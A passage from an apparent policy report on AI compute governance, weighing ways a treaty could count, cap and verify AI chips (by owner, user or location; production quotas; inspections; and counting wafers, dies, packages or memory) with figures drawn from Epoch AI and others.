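Counting chips by owner would put most of the world's AI computing power in the American account, including chips in foreign data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents using 8-bit arithmetic and counts the companies' chips wherever they are.

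Counting chips by their owner's nationality would be a poor guide to breakout. If relations collapsed, a government hosting an American-owned data centre could seize the building and its chips, while the owner could at best try to disable them remotely. Counting by location is therefore better for judging what a state could take over by force, though worse for judging what its companies can do in peacetime.

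Counts by user differ from counts by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic more than a million, again measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Almost all of this capacity belonged to their cloud partners, so a register of owners would barely show two of the world's leading AI developers. The same register would overstate Google's own use. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which also serves outside customers.

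The use of chips can also pass quickly from one company to another. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The chips did not move or change owner. Both companies are American, so a national account based on use would not have changed. A similar contract between companies from two countries would shift 300,000 H100-equivalents from one country's account to the other's without appearing in trade statistics.

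A user-based account would need to define "user". When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells the service to its own customers, the user could be Microsoft, OpenAI or the customer. Epoch AI had to make such choices, and thinks they may change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent. In a treaty, the choice could determine which country's allowance covers the chips. One workable rule would assign a chip to whoever can decide what it runs, which in this example would usually be Microsoft.

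The figures would also be less exact than customs data. OpenAI, unusually, has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, yet Epoch's 90 percent range for its computing power at the end of 2025 still runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies know much more precisely what each customer rents. A treaty that counted by user would have to make them disclose this, and would then depend on whether they knew who their customers really were.

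### The US rule of 19 November 2026

The United States had been limiting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 when it moved against remote rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

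The Bureau of Industry and Security's full rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

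"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the threshold equals roughly 758 H100s. The threshold applies to the total that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, supplies to such customers.

This threshold is loose by the standards of the Scher draft. At 40 percent of capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would reach that draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. It could run a separate job at each site, but it would struggle to use them together for one training run because linking the sites would bring them under a single threshold.

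The rule combines tests of user, location and ownership. The data-centre restriction depends on who uses the chips. A separate licence requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this second requirement if they meet reporting conditions. An American cloud company that meets those conditions can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one if it plans to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

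The rule also covers chips after delivery, unlike an annual trade account. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold years after it bought its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions.

Enforcement depends on what sellers and operators know about their customers, and a Chinese parent company can hide behind several layers of ownership. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which pick products or videos for users of online shops and social media. The same chips could train a language model when they aren't doing this work, and only monitoring their use would detect it. It is too early to say how well the rule works.

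An American rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 comes closer to a trade cap. One condition for a licence to sell certain AI chips to China is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The allowance rises with American sales, so the condition does not cap the total. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count towards the limit.

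Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest how much computing power a trade account could miss. The firm estimates that the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 would be 6 times what is available to Chinese companies. The ratio would rise to 12 if Washington enforced controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew its licences for sales of the H200, a successor to the H100. If American capacity is about the same in both cases, remote access, smuggling and licensed H200 sales would together provide about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies that year, but only the licensed sales would appear in China's declared chip imports.

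The comparison counts American capacity by location and Chinese capacity by user, so a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents could be counted twice. This may not matter much for a forecast, but treaty allowances calculated this way would not add up correctly.

### Exports to countries outside the treaty

From 1993, parties to the Montreal Protocol could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their consumption. Suppose the chip treaty has the same rule and Host refuses to join. Maker can then subtract only the 100 chips it sends to User, so its calculated consumption rises from 100 to 900. If its limit is 500, it must sell Host 400 fewer chips or reduce its own supply. Host would probably lose half its imports by staying out.

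The rule would not stop User from renting the chips that Host still gets, because it raises only the exporter's figure. To close that gap, the treaty would have to forbid a party's companies from renting capacity in non-parties, or count that capacity against the party.

It could also count some chips twice. Suppose Maker sends 100 chips to a server manufacturer in a non-party, which installs them and ships the servers to User. Maker can't subtract the chips and User must add them, so 100 chips raise the parties' combined consumption by 200. The treaty could let Maker subtract chips shown to have gone on to another party, but the proof would be the same kind of paperwork that the Florida defendants allegedly forged.

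Taiwan would need special treatment because it produces most of the world's AI chips and its disputed status makes it hard for it to join a treaty. If the parties treated it as an ordinary non-party, dies that one of them sent there for packaging could count against the sender's allowance twice, the second time on their return. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Taiwan is not a party, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for chips would have to let the parties treat trade with Taiwan as trade with a member.

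The rule would do little to limit a non-party that makes its own chips. If China stayed out of the treaty, the other parties could reduce its chip imports, but Chinese factories could keep adding to its supply.

### Transfer controls and trade as leverage

The Scher draft's approach to transfers is meant to keep chips inside its monitoring system, and the draft provides for export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. Its 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would apply regardless of which country a cluster was in or who owned it.

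This makes remote rental much less of a problem. Each party must prevent oversized training runs by any "entity within its jurisdiction". If a company from User trained a model in Host, Host would be responsible for the facility and User for the company. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run above the draft's lower threshold. The drawback is that foreign inspectors would work inside commercial data centres, which a trade account avoids.

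Others see trade as a way to get a treaty. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that would leave it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to bring China into a mutual agreement by threatening to throttle trade.

The Montreal Protocol set most limits as a percentage of past consumption. Applied to chips, that method would preserve much of the American lead in new supply, an outcome Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse. If they are right, baselines would be a serious obstacle to a consumption cap. Negotiators could instead let national allowances converge over time, but the United States would then have to accept a shrinking lead.

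The threat would also have to work, and China would have less to fear from losing chip imports if its companies could still rent or smuggle the computing power they needed. Rhodium Group considers closing both routes a prerequisite for any coherent American policy. China's own chip production could weaken the threat further. In Rhodium's strict-enforcement scenario, the American advantage in 2030 is 17 to 1 if that production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but the incentive he describes is real, so throttling would probably be most useful as a short-lived threat.

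## Capping annual chip production

A production cap would limit the number of AI chips a country's factories make each year. Governments could apply it at the factory without using customs data or knowing who later owns or rents the chips. If every country with a chip factory joined the treaty, national caps would limit the world's new supply, as they did for ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Output, capacity, licences and halts

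A treaty could limit production capacity instead of output, for example by limiting how many lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, a country's factories have. The difference matters most for breakout, when a country abandons the treaty's limits. Suppose a country's factories can make 4 million AI chips a year and a treaty caps their output at 1 million. If the country withdraws, it can make 4 million the following year, because it still has the machines. Under a capacity limit, it would first have to buy or build more machines, which could take years.

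It is hard to limit production capacity for AI chips alone, because some production lines make both AI chips and phone chips. A limit tight enough to restrict AI chips would also restrict phone chips, while the owner could get around a looser limit by switching lines from phone chips to AI chips.

Licensing chip production doesn't necessarily cap it, because a government can license every factory without limiting how many chips each one makes. Some proposals restrict only who may receive chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict exports to states that don't comply with international safeguards. Total world production could keep growing under such an agreement.

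A complete halt is a production cap of zero. It makes violations easier to recognise, since any new AI chip would break the cap, but inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they were making only other kinds of chip.

### Two published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only two would cap chip production, the Scher draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Six of the eight would track production, but most of those six would not limit it.

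Article VI, paragraph 7 of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows but does not require the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to limit total annual production of AI chips. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a party from stockpiling chips that would help it build superintelligence quickly after withdrawing. The draft gives no figure and no rule for dividing the total among countries.

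The paragraph's stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of excess production capacity, but capping output doesn't remove any capacity. Another part of Article VI does more to prevent this build-up by requiring the Executive Council's consensus for any sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country. The United States could therefore block new machines for Chinese factories, and China could block them for American ones. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing for many. They particularly fear that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Their equipment rule would slow that build-up but leave existing factories in place.

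Under the same article, if the treaty's technical body can't track production at a factory, that factory must also stop making AI chips until the body approves the monitoring. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue because new chips could bring benefits, but they keep a worldwide halt as a fallback in case monitoring fails or smuggling gets out of control.

Al Ramiah and colleagues give production quotas a larger role, making them part of a "pause button" for large training runs. Governments would define a high-performance AI chip, using measures such as memory bandwidth or benchmark scores. Each country or bloc would then divide a quota among its manufacturers, coordinating with the others through a treaty or an alliance of chip producers. Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand or stockpiles changed.

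A manufacturer would need a licence to produce above a set level. If it exceeded its quota or falsified its reports, it could be fined and lose its licence, its public contracts or its access to lithography machines and design software. Manufacturers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and national regulators, with help from international inspectors, would compare the entries with factory output and shipping data. This proposal gives no figures for the quotas either. Its examples of participants include the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China.

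### Drug quotas and oil quotas

Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on two quota systems. In one, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets an annual production quota for each drug in the two most strictly controlled categories. The 2026 quotas cover estimated medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, as well as lawful exports and reserve stocks (Federal Register, 2026). Officials can estimate medical need from prescriptions and past sales. Nobody has a comparable measure of how many AI chips the world needs, so governments would have to base a chip quota on a judgment about risk, which they would dispute.

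Drug quotas also show how hard it is to forecast demand on time. The DEA proposed its 2026 quotas on 28 November 2025 and took public comments until 15 December. It received 5,044 comments and published the final order on 5 January, after the year had begun. It was still adjusting the 2026 quotas in late November of that year, according to *DEA Adjusts Cannabis-Related And Psychedelic Drug Production Quotas For 2026* (Angell, 2026). Two weeks earlier, it had moved to raise some 2027 quotas dramatically, according to *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027* (Angell, 2026).

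Medicines for common conditions have needed late changes too. In early September 2024, DEA adjusted that year's quotas for two ingredients of attention deficit disorder drugs. Later that month, its *Proposed Adjustments to the Aggregate Production Quotas* (2024) proposed changes for several other substances. The economist Marta Wosinska, in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, argues that Congress should change the law and move the quotas to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. A single national agency can at least correct a mistake on its own, whereas under the Scher draft the United States and China would have to agree on the correction.

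The other model is OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, which has set production quotas for its members since 1982. The quotas support the price of oil, so each member wants the others to comply, but it can earn more by exceeding its own quota, and members have often done so. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia compensated by cutting its own output, but in late 1985 it began pumping more, and the price collapsed the following year. OPEC compares members' reports with outside estimates, so it usually knows who is overproducing, but it has little power to punish them.

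A chip quota would create the same temptation, because scarcity would raise the price of every extra chip. But the penalties could be much stronger, because a chip factory depends on foreign machines, parts and software, while an oil exporter can keep pumping without OPEC's help. Those penalties would work only if the governments that control these supplies were willing to cut off their own companies' best customers.

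Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to produce less. Much of the money was for leaving land unplanted, which limited capacity, but a farmer could idle his worst fields and work the others harder. A chip company with a limited number of machines could likewise raise its output by getting more working dies from each wafer.

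### A quota in chips or in computing power

Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit the number of chips, but such a quota becomes looser with each new generation. Suppose a treaty allows one million chips a year, and manufacturers replace the H100 with a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second, which is roughly how much faster Nvidia's later B200 is in 16-bit arithmetic. The same quota would then add 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year. To keep adding only one million H100-equivalents a year, the treaty would have to cut the quota to about 435,000 chips.

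Setting the cap in number of chips, not computing power, could defeat the Scher draft's aim of modest expansion. Suppose the world has 10 million H100s, 1 million of them retire each year, and the Executive Council allows 3 percent growth by capping annual production at 1.3 million chips. If the new chips are 2.3 times as fast, they add about 3 million H100-equivalents while 1 million retire, so total computing power grows by about 20 percent.

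A quota on the number of chips would also encourage manufacturers to put as much computing power as they can into each one. A quota in H100-equivalents would remove that incentive by counting more powerful chips more heavily, as the Montreal Protocol does with chemicals that destroy more ozone. Officials would then have to rate the computing power of every new design in an agreed number format before its maker could produce it under the quota. They would also have to decide which component to count.

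### Few plants, and China's among them

The case for a production cap starts with how few plants can make AI chips. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and most AI chips come from a version of its five-nanometre process that probably only two or three plants can run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that make any cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

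China is the difficult exception because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already produces some notable AI chips. If China stayed out of the treaty, it could undermine a cap without hiding its factories. Suppose the members make 9 million chips a year and China makes 1 million. If the members halve their output and China doubles its own, the world total falls from 10 million to 6.5 million, but China's share rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent. The cap would still slow AI overall, but the members would probably abandon it if they regarded China as a rival.

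Getting China to join would solve this problem but would be hard. Quotas based on past output would face the same objection as consumption baselines, and the Scher draft would also let the United States veto new machines for China's factories. China would have to accept a lasting limit on an industry it is spending heavily to build.

### Could a country hide a plant?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anybody to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. If dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power, a smaller and simpler plant might be enough, though they argue that hidden data centres would become a problem sooner. Scher and Thiergart also think that governments could prevent secret production for years by tracking critical equipment such as ASML's machines, unless highly capable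 AI helps somebody develop another way of making chips.

Inspectors for a chip treaty would probably depend on national intelligence services, at least to tell them where to look, as nuclear inspectors often have. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at the four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency had investigated undeclared nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Chip inspectors would have one advantage, because ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and its sales records would show where every new one had gone.

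### What inspectors would check

Baker lists three ways to produce AI chips secretly and suggests checks for each, mostly adapted from nuclear arms control. He designed the checks for a register of chips, but they would also work for a production cap.

| Way to exceed a quota | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| Under-report what declared machines produce | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; records of materials bought; monitoring of everything that leaves the plant |
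| Run undeclared machines in a declared plant | Searches of the plant; comparison of the building with its declared design, to find hidden rooms; monitoring of deliveries |
| Build a secret plant | Satellites and other intelligence; suppliers' sales records; inspections at short notice |

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims, is not producing or shipping chips without authorisation, and includes any control features the treaty requires in its chips. Inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as "High", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think governments could put it in place in under a year. They assume that governments worldwide are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low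 confidence in most of their ratings. The rating is therefore some evidence that the inspections are technically feasible, but it doesn't show that governments would admit the inspectors.

The number of plants is manageable. By Baker's figures, the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, so permanent teams at fewer than 20 plants would be a modest addition.

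In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest the simpler check of estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This estimate can be too loose to enforce an AI chip quota. Suppose a plant has ten machines, each able to print a million wafer layers a year, and a finished wafer needs 15 layers. The plant can finish at most about 670,000 wafers, or 20 million AI dies at 30 working dies per wafer. If most of its wafers are for phones and its AI quota is 2 million dies, inspectors could not tell from this maximum that it had made 3 million. They would also need to know which designs the plant was printing.

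Perimeter checks would also have to detect much smaller shipments than they did for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving certain plants, but only those large enough to carry a missile. At 40 working dies per wafer, 10,000 AI dies fit on 250 wafers, which a small van could carry. Whoever took them would still need memory and advanced packaging, so inspectors at those later steps would have another chance to detect the diversion.

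Counting chips is easier than proving that nobody has tampered with them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to check the integrity of chips from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks and neutral third-party verifiers. A treaty that only capped the number of chips produced could do without many of these checks, but one that relied on control features inside the chips would need them.

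### Fewer chips and better algorithms

Even a perfectly enforced cap helps only if fewer chips mean less dangerous AI. Better algorithms weaken that link. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, the delay from having only a fraction of the computing power is:

delay in years = log(1 ÷ fraction) ÷ log(3)

If a cap leaves developers with half the computing power they would otherwise have, better algorithms make up the difference in about 7.6 months. If it leaves them with a tenth, this takes about 2.1 years. These estimates assume that algorithms improve just as fast when chips are scarce. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the true delay could be longer, but nobody knows by how much. A cap could also delay developers longer if governments kept tightening it or combined it with limits on research, as the Scher draft does.

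The link is also weak for small training runs. An annual quota of one million H100s would supply 12,500 new clusters of 80 chips each, and each cluster could reach the Scher draft's upper threshold in about a year. Governments need to monitor compute use to enforce a threshold that low. A production cap is better suited to slowing training runs that need a substantial share of the world's chips.

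### Existing chips and harmless uses

A production cap does not limit how people use the chips they already have. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. A quota of one million would add about 5 percent to that number in its first year. Supporters can reply that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the cap would gradually affect the whole stock. That reply is reasonable for a treaty meant to slow growth over a decade, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears what a rival could do with its present chips next month.

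A cap also makes chips scarcer for hospitals and universities, as well as for companies that train frontier models. The harmless users might lose access first, since the largest AI companies can usually pay more. Governments could reserve part of the quota for approved uses, but they would then have to monitor how buyers used the chips, which a production cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

The effect on other electronics should be smaller. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can easily tell current AI chips from phone chips, because the AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for AI arithmetic. Manufacturers would have a reason to blur that distinction once a quota depended on it, for instance by designing chips that fell just outside the legal definition.

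### Who profits from scarcity

A cap could make existing manufacturers richer. Suppose they sell 4 million chips a year at $30,000 each, close to the price of an H100 in 2025, and each chip costs $10,000 to make. Their profit is $80 billion. If a cap cuts sales to 3 million and the price rises to $45,000, their profit rises to $105 billion. OPEC's members accept quotas for much the same reason. A new company without a quota couldn't compete for any of this profit.

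Governments could auction the quota and keep most of the extra profit for the public. They might leave some of it with the manufacturers, whose opposition could otherwise stop the treaty. Either way, chip buyers would pay more, so AI companies would have good reason to lobby against the cap.

### The rush before a cap begins

Companies that expect a cap have a reason to produce as much as possible before it starts. They can sell or stockpile the extra chips, and they may win a larger quota if governments base it on recent output. Nobody has capped chip production, so the evidence comes from other industries. During the ozone talks, participants noticed that plants were being built early. In the 1980s, several OPEC members sharply raised their declared oil reserves, which could help justify a larger quota. Many analysts doubted the new figures.

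Basing quotas on production in a year that has already passed, as the Montreal Protocol did, removes the incentive to produce more to get a larger quota, but it doesn't prevent stockpiling. Suppose factories make 4 million chips a year and a treaty caps production at 1 million a year, starting two years after signature. Even if the factories don't speed up, they will make 8 million chips before the cap begins, as many as it would then allow in eight years.

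Memory and packaging plants take time to expand, which would limit how much manufacturers could increase production before a cap. Governments could also freeze production on the day they announce the talks, or subtract chips made after that day from later quotas. For a freeze, governments would have to act before they had agreed on a treaty. Subtracting chips from quotas would require reliable production records starting from the announcement, so monitoring at the plants would have to begin well before the cap.

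## Wafers, dies, packages or memory: which manufacturing step to count

A production cap needs a rule for when a chip counts as made. A treaty could count logic wafers as they leave the factory, dies that pass testing, finished packages, or the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that go into those packages. Most of the world's HBM goes into AI chips, but most advanced logic wafers become processors for phones, computers and networking equipment.

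A good counting point is a step that every AI chip passes through and few other products do. It need not be the scarcest step, because a treaty that allows a million packages a year limits the world to at most a million new AI chips, even if some packaging machines stand idle. The scarcest step also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, memory then became the tighter limit, and logic supply may tighten as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

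### What one wafer yields

The logic die in an H100 measures 814 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has enough area for 86 of them, but it holds only about 63 whole dies because rectangular dies leave unusable space at its round edge. At an illustrative yield of 80 percent, meaning that 80 percent of the dies pass testing, about 50 work.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, each combine two large dies with eight memory stacks. On that design, 50 dies make 25 packages and need 200 stacks. Some packages then fail, and nobody can recover the die or the memory from a failed one, as Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* explains. If two of the 25 fail, the factory has used 50 good dies and 200 stacks to make 23 chips. In general:

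wafers needed = finished chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

For 100 wafers, the counts come out as follows:

| Die yield | Packaging yield | Good dies | Packages started | Stacks used | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 3,150 | 1,575 | 12,600 | 1,496 |
| 80% | 95% | 5,040 | 2,520 | 20,160 | 2,394 |
| 80% | 85% | 5,040 | 2,520 | 20,160 | 2,142 |

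Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85 percent and packaging yields for the older version of CoWoS at 95 to 99 percent. A manufacturer that raised its die yield from 50 to 80 percent would make 60 percent more chips without exceeding a wafer quota. A quota on good dies or on memory stacks would remove that gain, though better packaging could still add about 12 percent. Only a quota on finished chips would not be affected by changes in yield.

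Yield also depends on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly:

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would. By the same formula, about 18 percent would work at 665 square millimetres and 35 percent at 400, which are roughly the die sizes in Huawei's Ascend 910C (2025) and Ascend 950 (2026) AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield. A quota on the number of dies would count a 400-square-millimetre die the same as an 814-square-millimetre one, so the quota should instead limit total die area or, better, rated computing power.

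### Which count follows computing power

A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but it contains two dies of similar size to the H100's one. A manufacturer that switched from H100s to B200s would gain about 130 percent more computing power under a quota on packages, but only about 15 percent more under a quota on dies. The die count works well here because both chips use versions of the same TSMC process. A denser process fits more circuits into the same area, so the treaty would have to rate the dies again.

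Memory grew nearly in step with computing power from the H100 to the B200, which has 2.4 times as much memory, but the two will not always grow together. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips will deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026 and about nine times as much in 2028. If a treaty gave both companies equal memory quotas in 2028, Nvidia could add about nine times as much computing power as Huawei. A memory quota would have to be set in gigabytes rather than stacks, because stacks differ in size. Many that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024 hold 16 gigabytes each, while those in Nvidia's B300 hold 36. Designers would respond to the quota by using less memory per chip. Nvidia is already considering less memory for a future chip because high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

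### Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Its fuller quarterly model gives about 87 percent of packaging, 90 percent of memory and 10 percent of logic. Part of the difference comes from the assumed lag between making the logic dies and shipping the finished chip, which is about 16 weeks in the first estimate and 10 weeks in the fuller model. With the shorter lag, the model counts more output from late 2025, when TSMC produced more, and this lowers the AI share.

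Companies rarely publish the number of AI chips they make, so Epoch AI estimates it. It divides a designer's revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, then adds unsold and unfinished chips. It then uses die sizes, memory capacities and yields to calculate how many wafers and how much memory those chips needed.

Each component's supply must be estimated separately. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers and $10.08 billion from its 5-nanometre family. At assumed prices of $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, that is about 400,000 and 576,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the market, so world output was about 1.09 million wafers. For packaging, Epoch AI takes analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. For memory, it divides a supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's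 estimated market share, then checks the result against a 2025 market of $35 billion.

Epoch AI's annual figures agree fairly well with other estimates. The 3-nanometre wafer counts for 2025 from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, are 4 to 12 percent lower than Epoch AI's, depending on the quarter. For Google's use of CoWoS in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan 96,000, though the bank's figure may include other companies' chips. Epoch AI ran its model 10,000 times with different assumptions. In about 5 percent of the runs, the four designers used more memory in 2025 than the industry had made, which is impossible and gives some idea of the margin of error. Quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones because they depend on guesses about when a company built up its inventory.

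These percentages also understate AI's total share, because Epoch AI doesn't track Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several other designers. It counts whatever the four designers it tracks did not use as "Other", along with idle capacity and errors. "Other" accounted for 36 percent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, and fell to 15 percent the next quarter. The spike coincided with a rush by Chinese companies to buy memory before American export controls took effect.

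Memory is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component cost rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. With the worst combination of errors in the cost estimates, the first figure could be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent and the second from 54 to 73. These ranges overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but newer chips carry much more memory. But cost is a poor guide to computing power. The two logic dies that do a B200's calculations account for about $900 of its roughly $6,400 cost, and the memory accounts for $2,900.

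| Counting point | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers, 2025 | Link to computing power | What can distort the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC, about 90 percent; SMIC in China on older processes | About 10 percent | Loose | Phone chips, rising yields, a cut-off that leaves out older processes |
| Good dies | The same factories | Probably under 2 percent by number | Close within one process generation | Die size, good dies reported as scrap, old stock |
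| Packages | Mostly TSMC; Intel and others growing | About 87 percent of CoWoS | Close if each design has a rating | More dies per package, non-AI packages, other packaging firms |
| Memory stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; CXMT in China starting | About 90 percent by value | Indirect | Chips without HBM, stack size, old stock |

The figure for good dies is a rough calculation. A wafer holds about 440 phone-sized dies but only 63 large AI dies, so if AI chips take 10 percent of the wafers and phone-sized chips take the rest, AI chips account for under 2 percent of the dies. Inspectors who counted dies would have to find the AI dies among hundreds of millions of others. They would also need access to test results, because a manufacturer could report a working die as scrap and sell it later. Under the Scher draft, finished chips that are broken or surplus count as functional until the treaty's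 technical body certifies their destruction. A treaty could apply the same rule to rejected dies.

### Changes during 2026

Epoch AI's component series ends in 2025, and the packaging figures in particular have changed since. Cortex Advisory, a research firm, cites estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 in its model. If capacity grows steadily from the end of 2025, the two ranges imply about 1.2 million and 1.0 million wafers for 2026. Outside estimates of a single company's capacity therefore differ by about a fifth, a gap that inspectors with access to TSMC's records could resolve.

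Demand for CoWoS still exceeds supply. In July, TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Morgan Stanley forecasts that major customers will want 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Some of those wafers will not become AI chips. Nvidia uses one version of CoWoS for its Vera central processors, which direct the work of a server, and another for network switches. The Vera processors alone could take more than 100,000 wafers. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley also expects demand for processors to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share. A treaty that counted every CoWoS package as an AI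 chip would have been nearly accurate in 2025 but would become less accurate over time.

AI's share of logic wafers is probably rising. According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), Amazon's chip unit has obtained more 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC, although Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced lines. If this continued, a wafer count would become a somewhat better measure of AI chips. The share would still have to rise a lot for the measure to be a good one, because Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined.

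Memory remains concentrated. SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

### Chips without high-bandwidth memory

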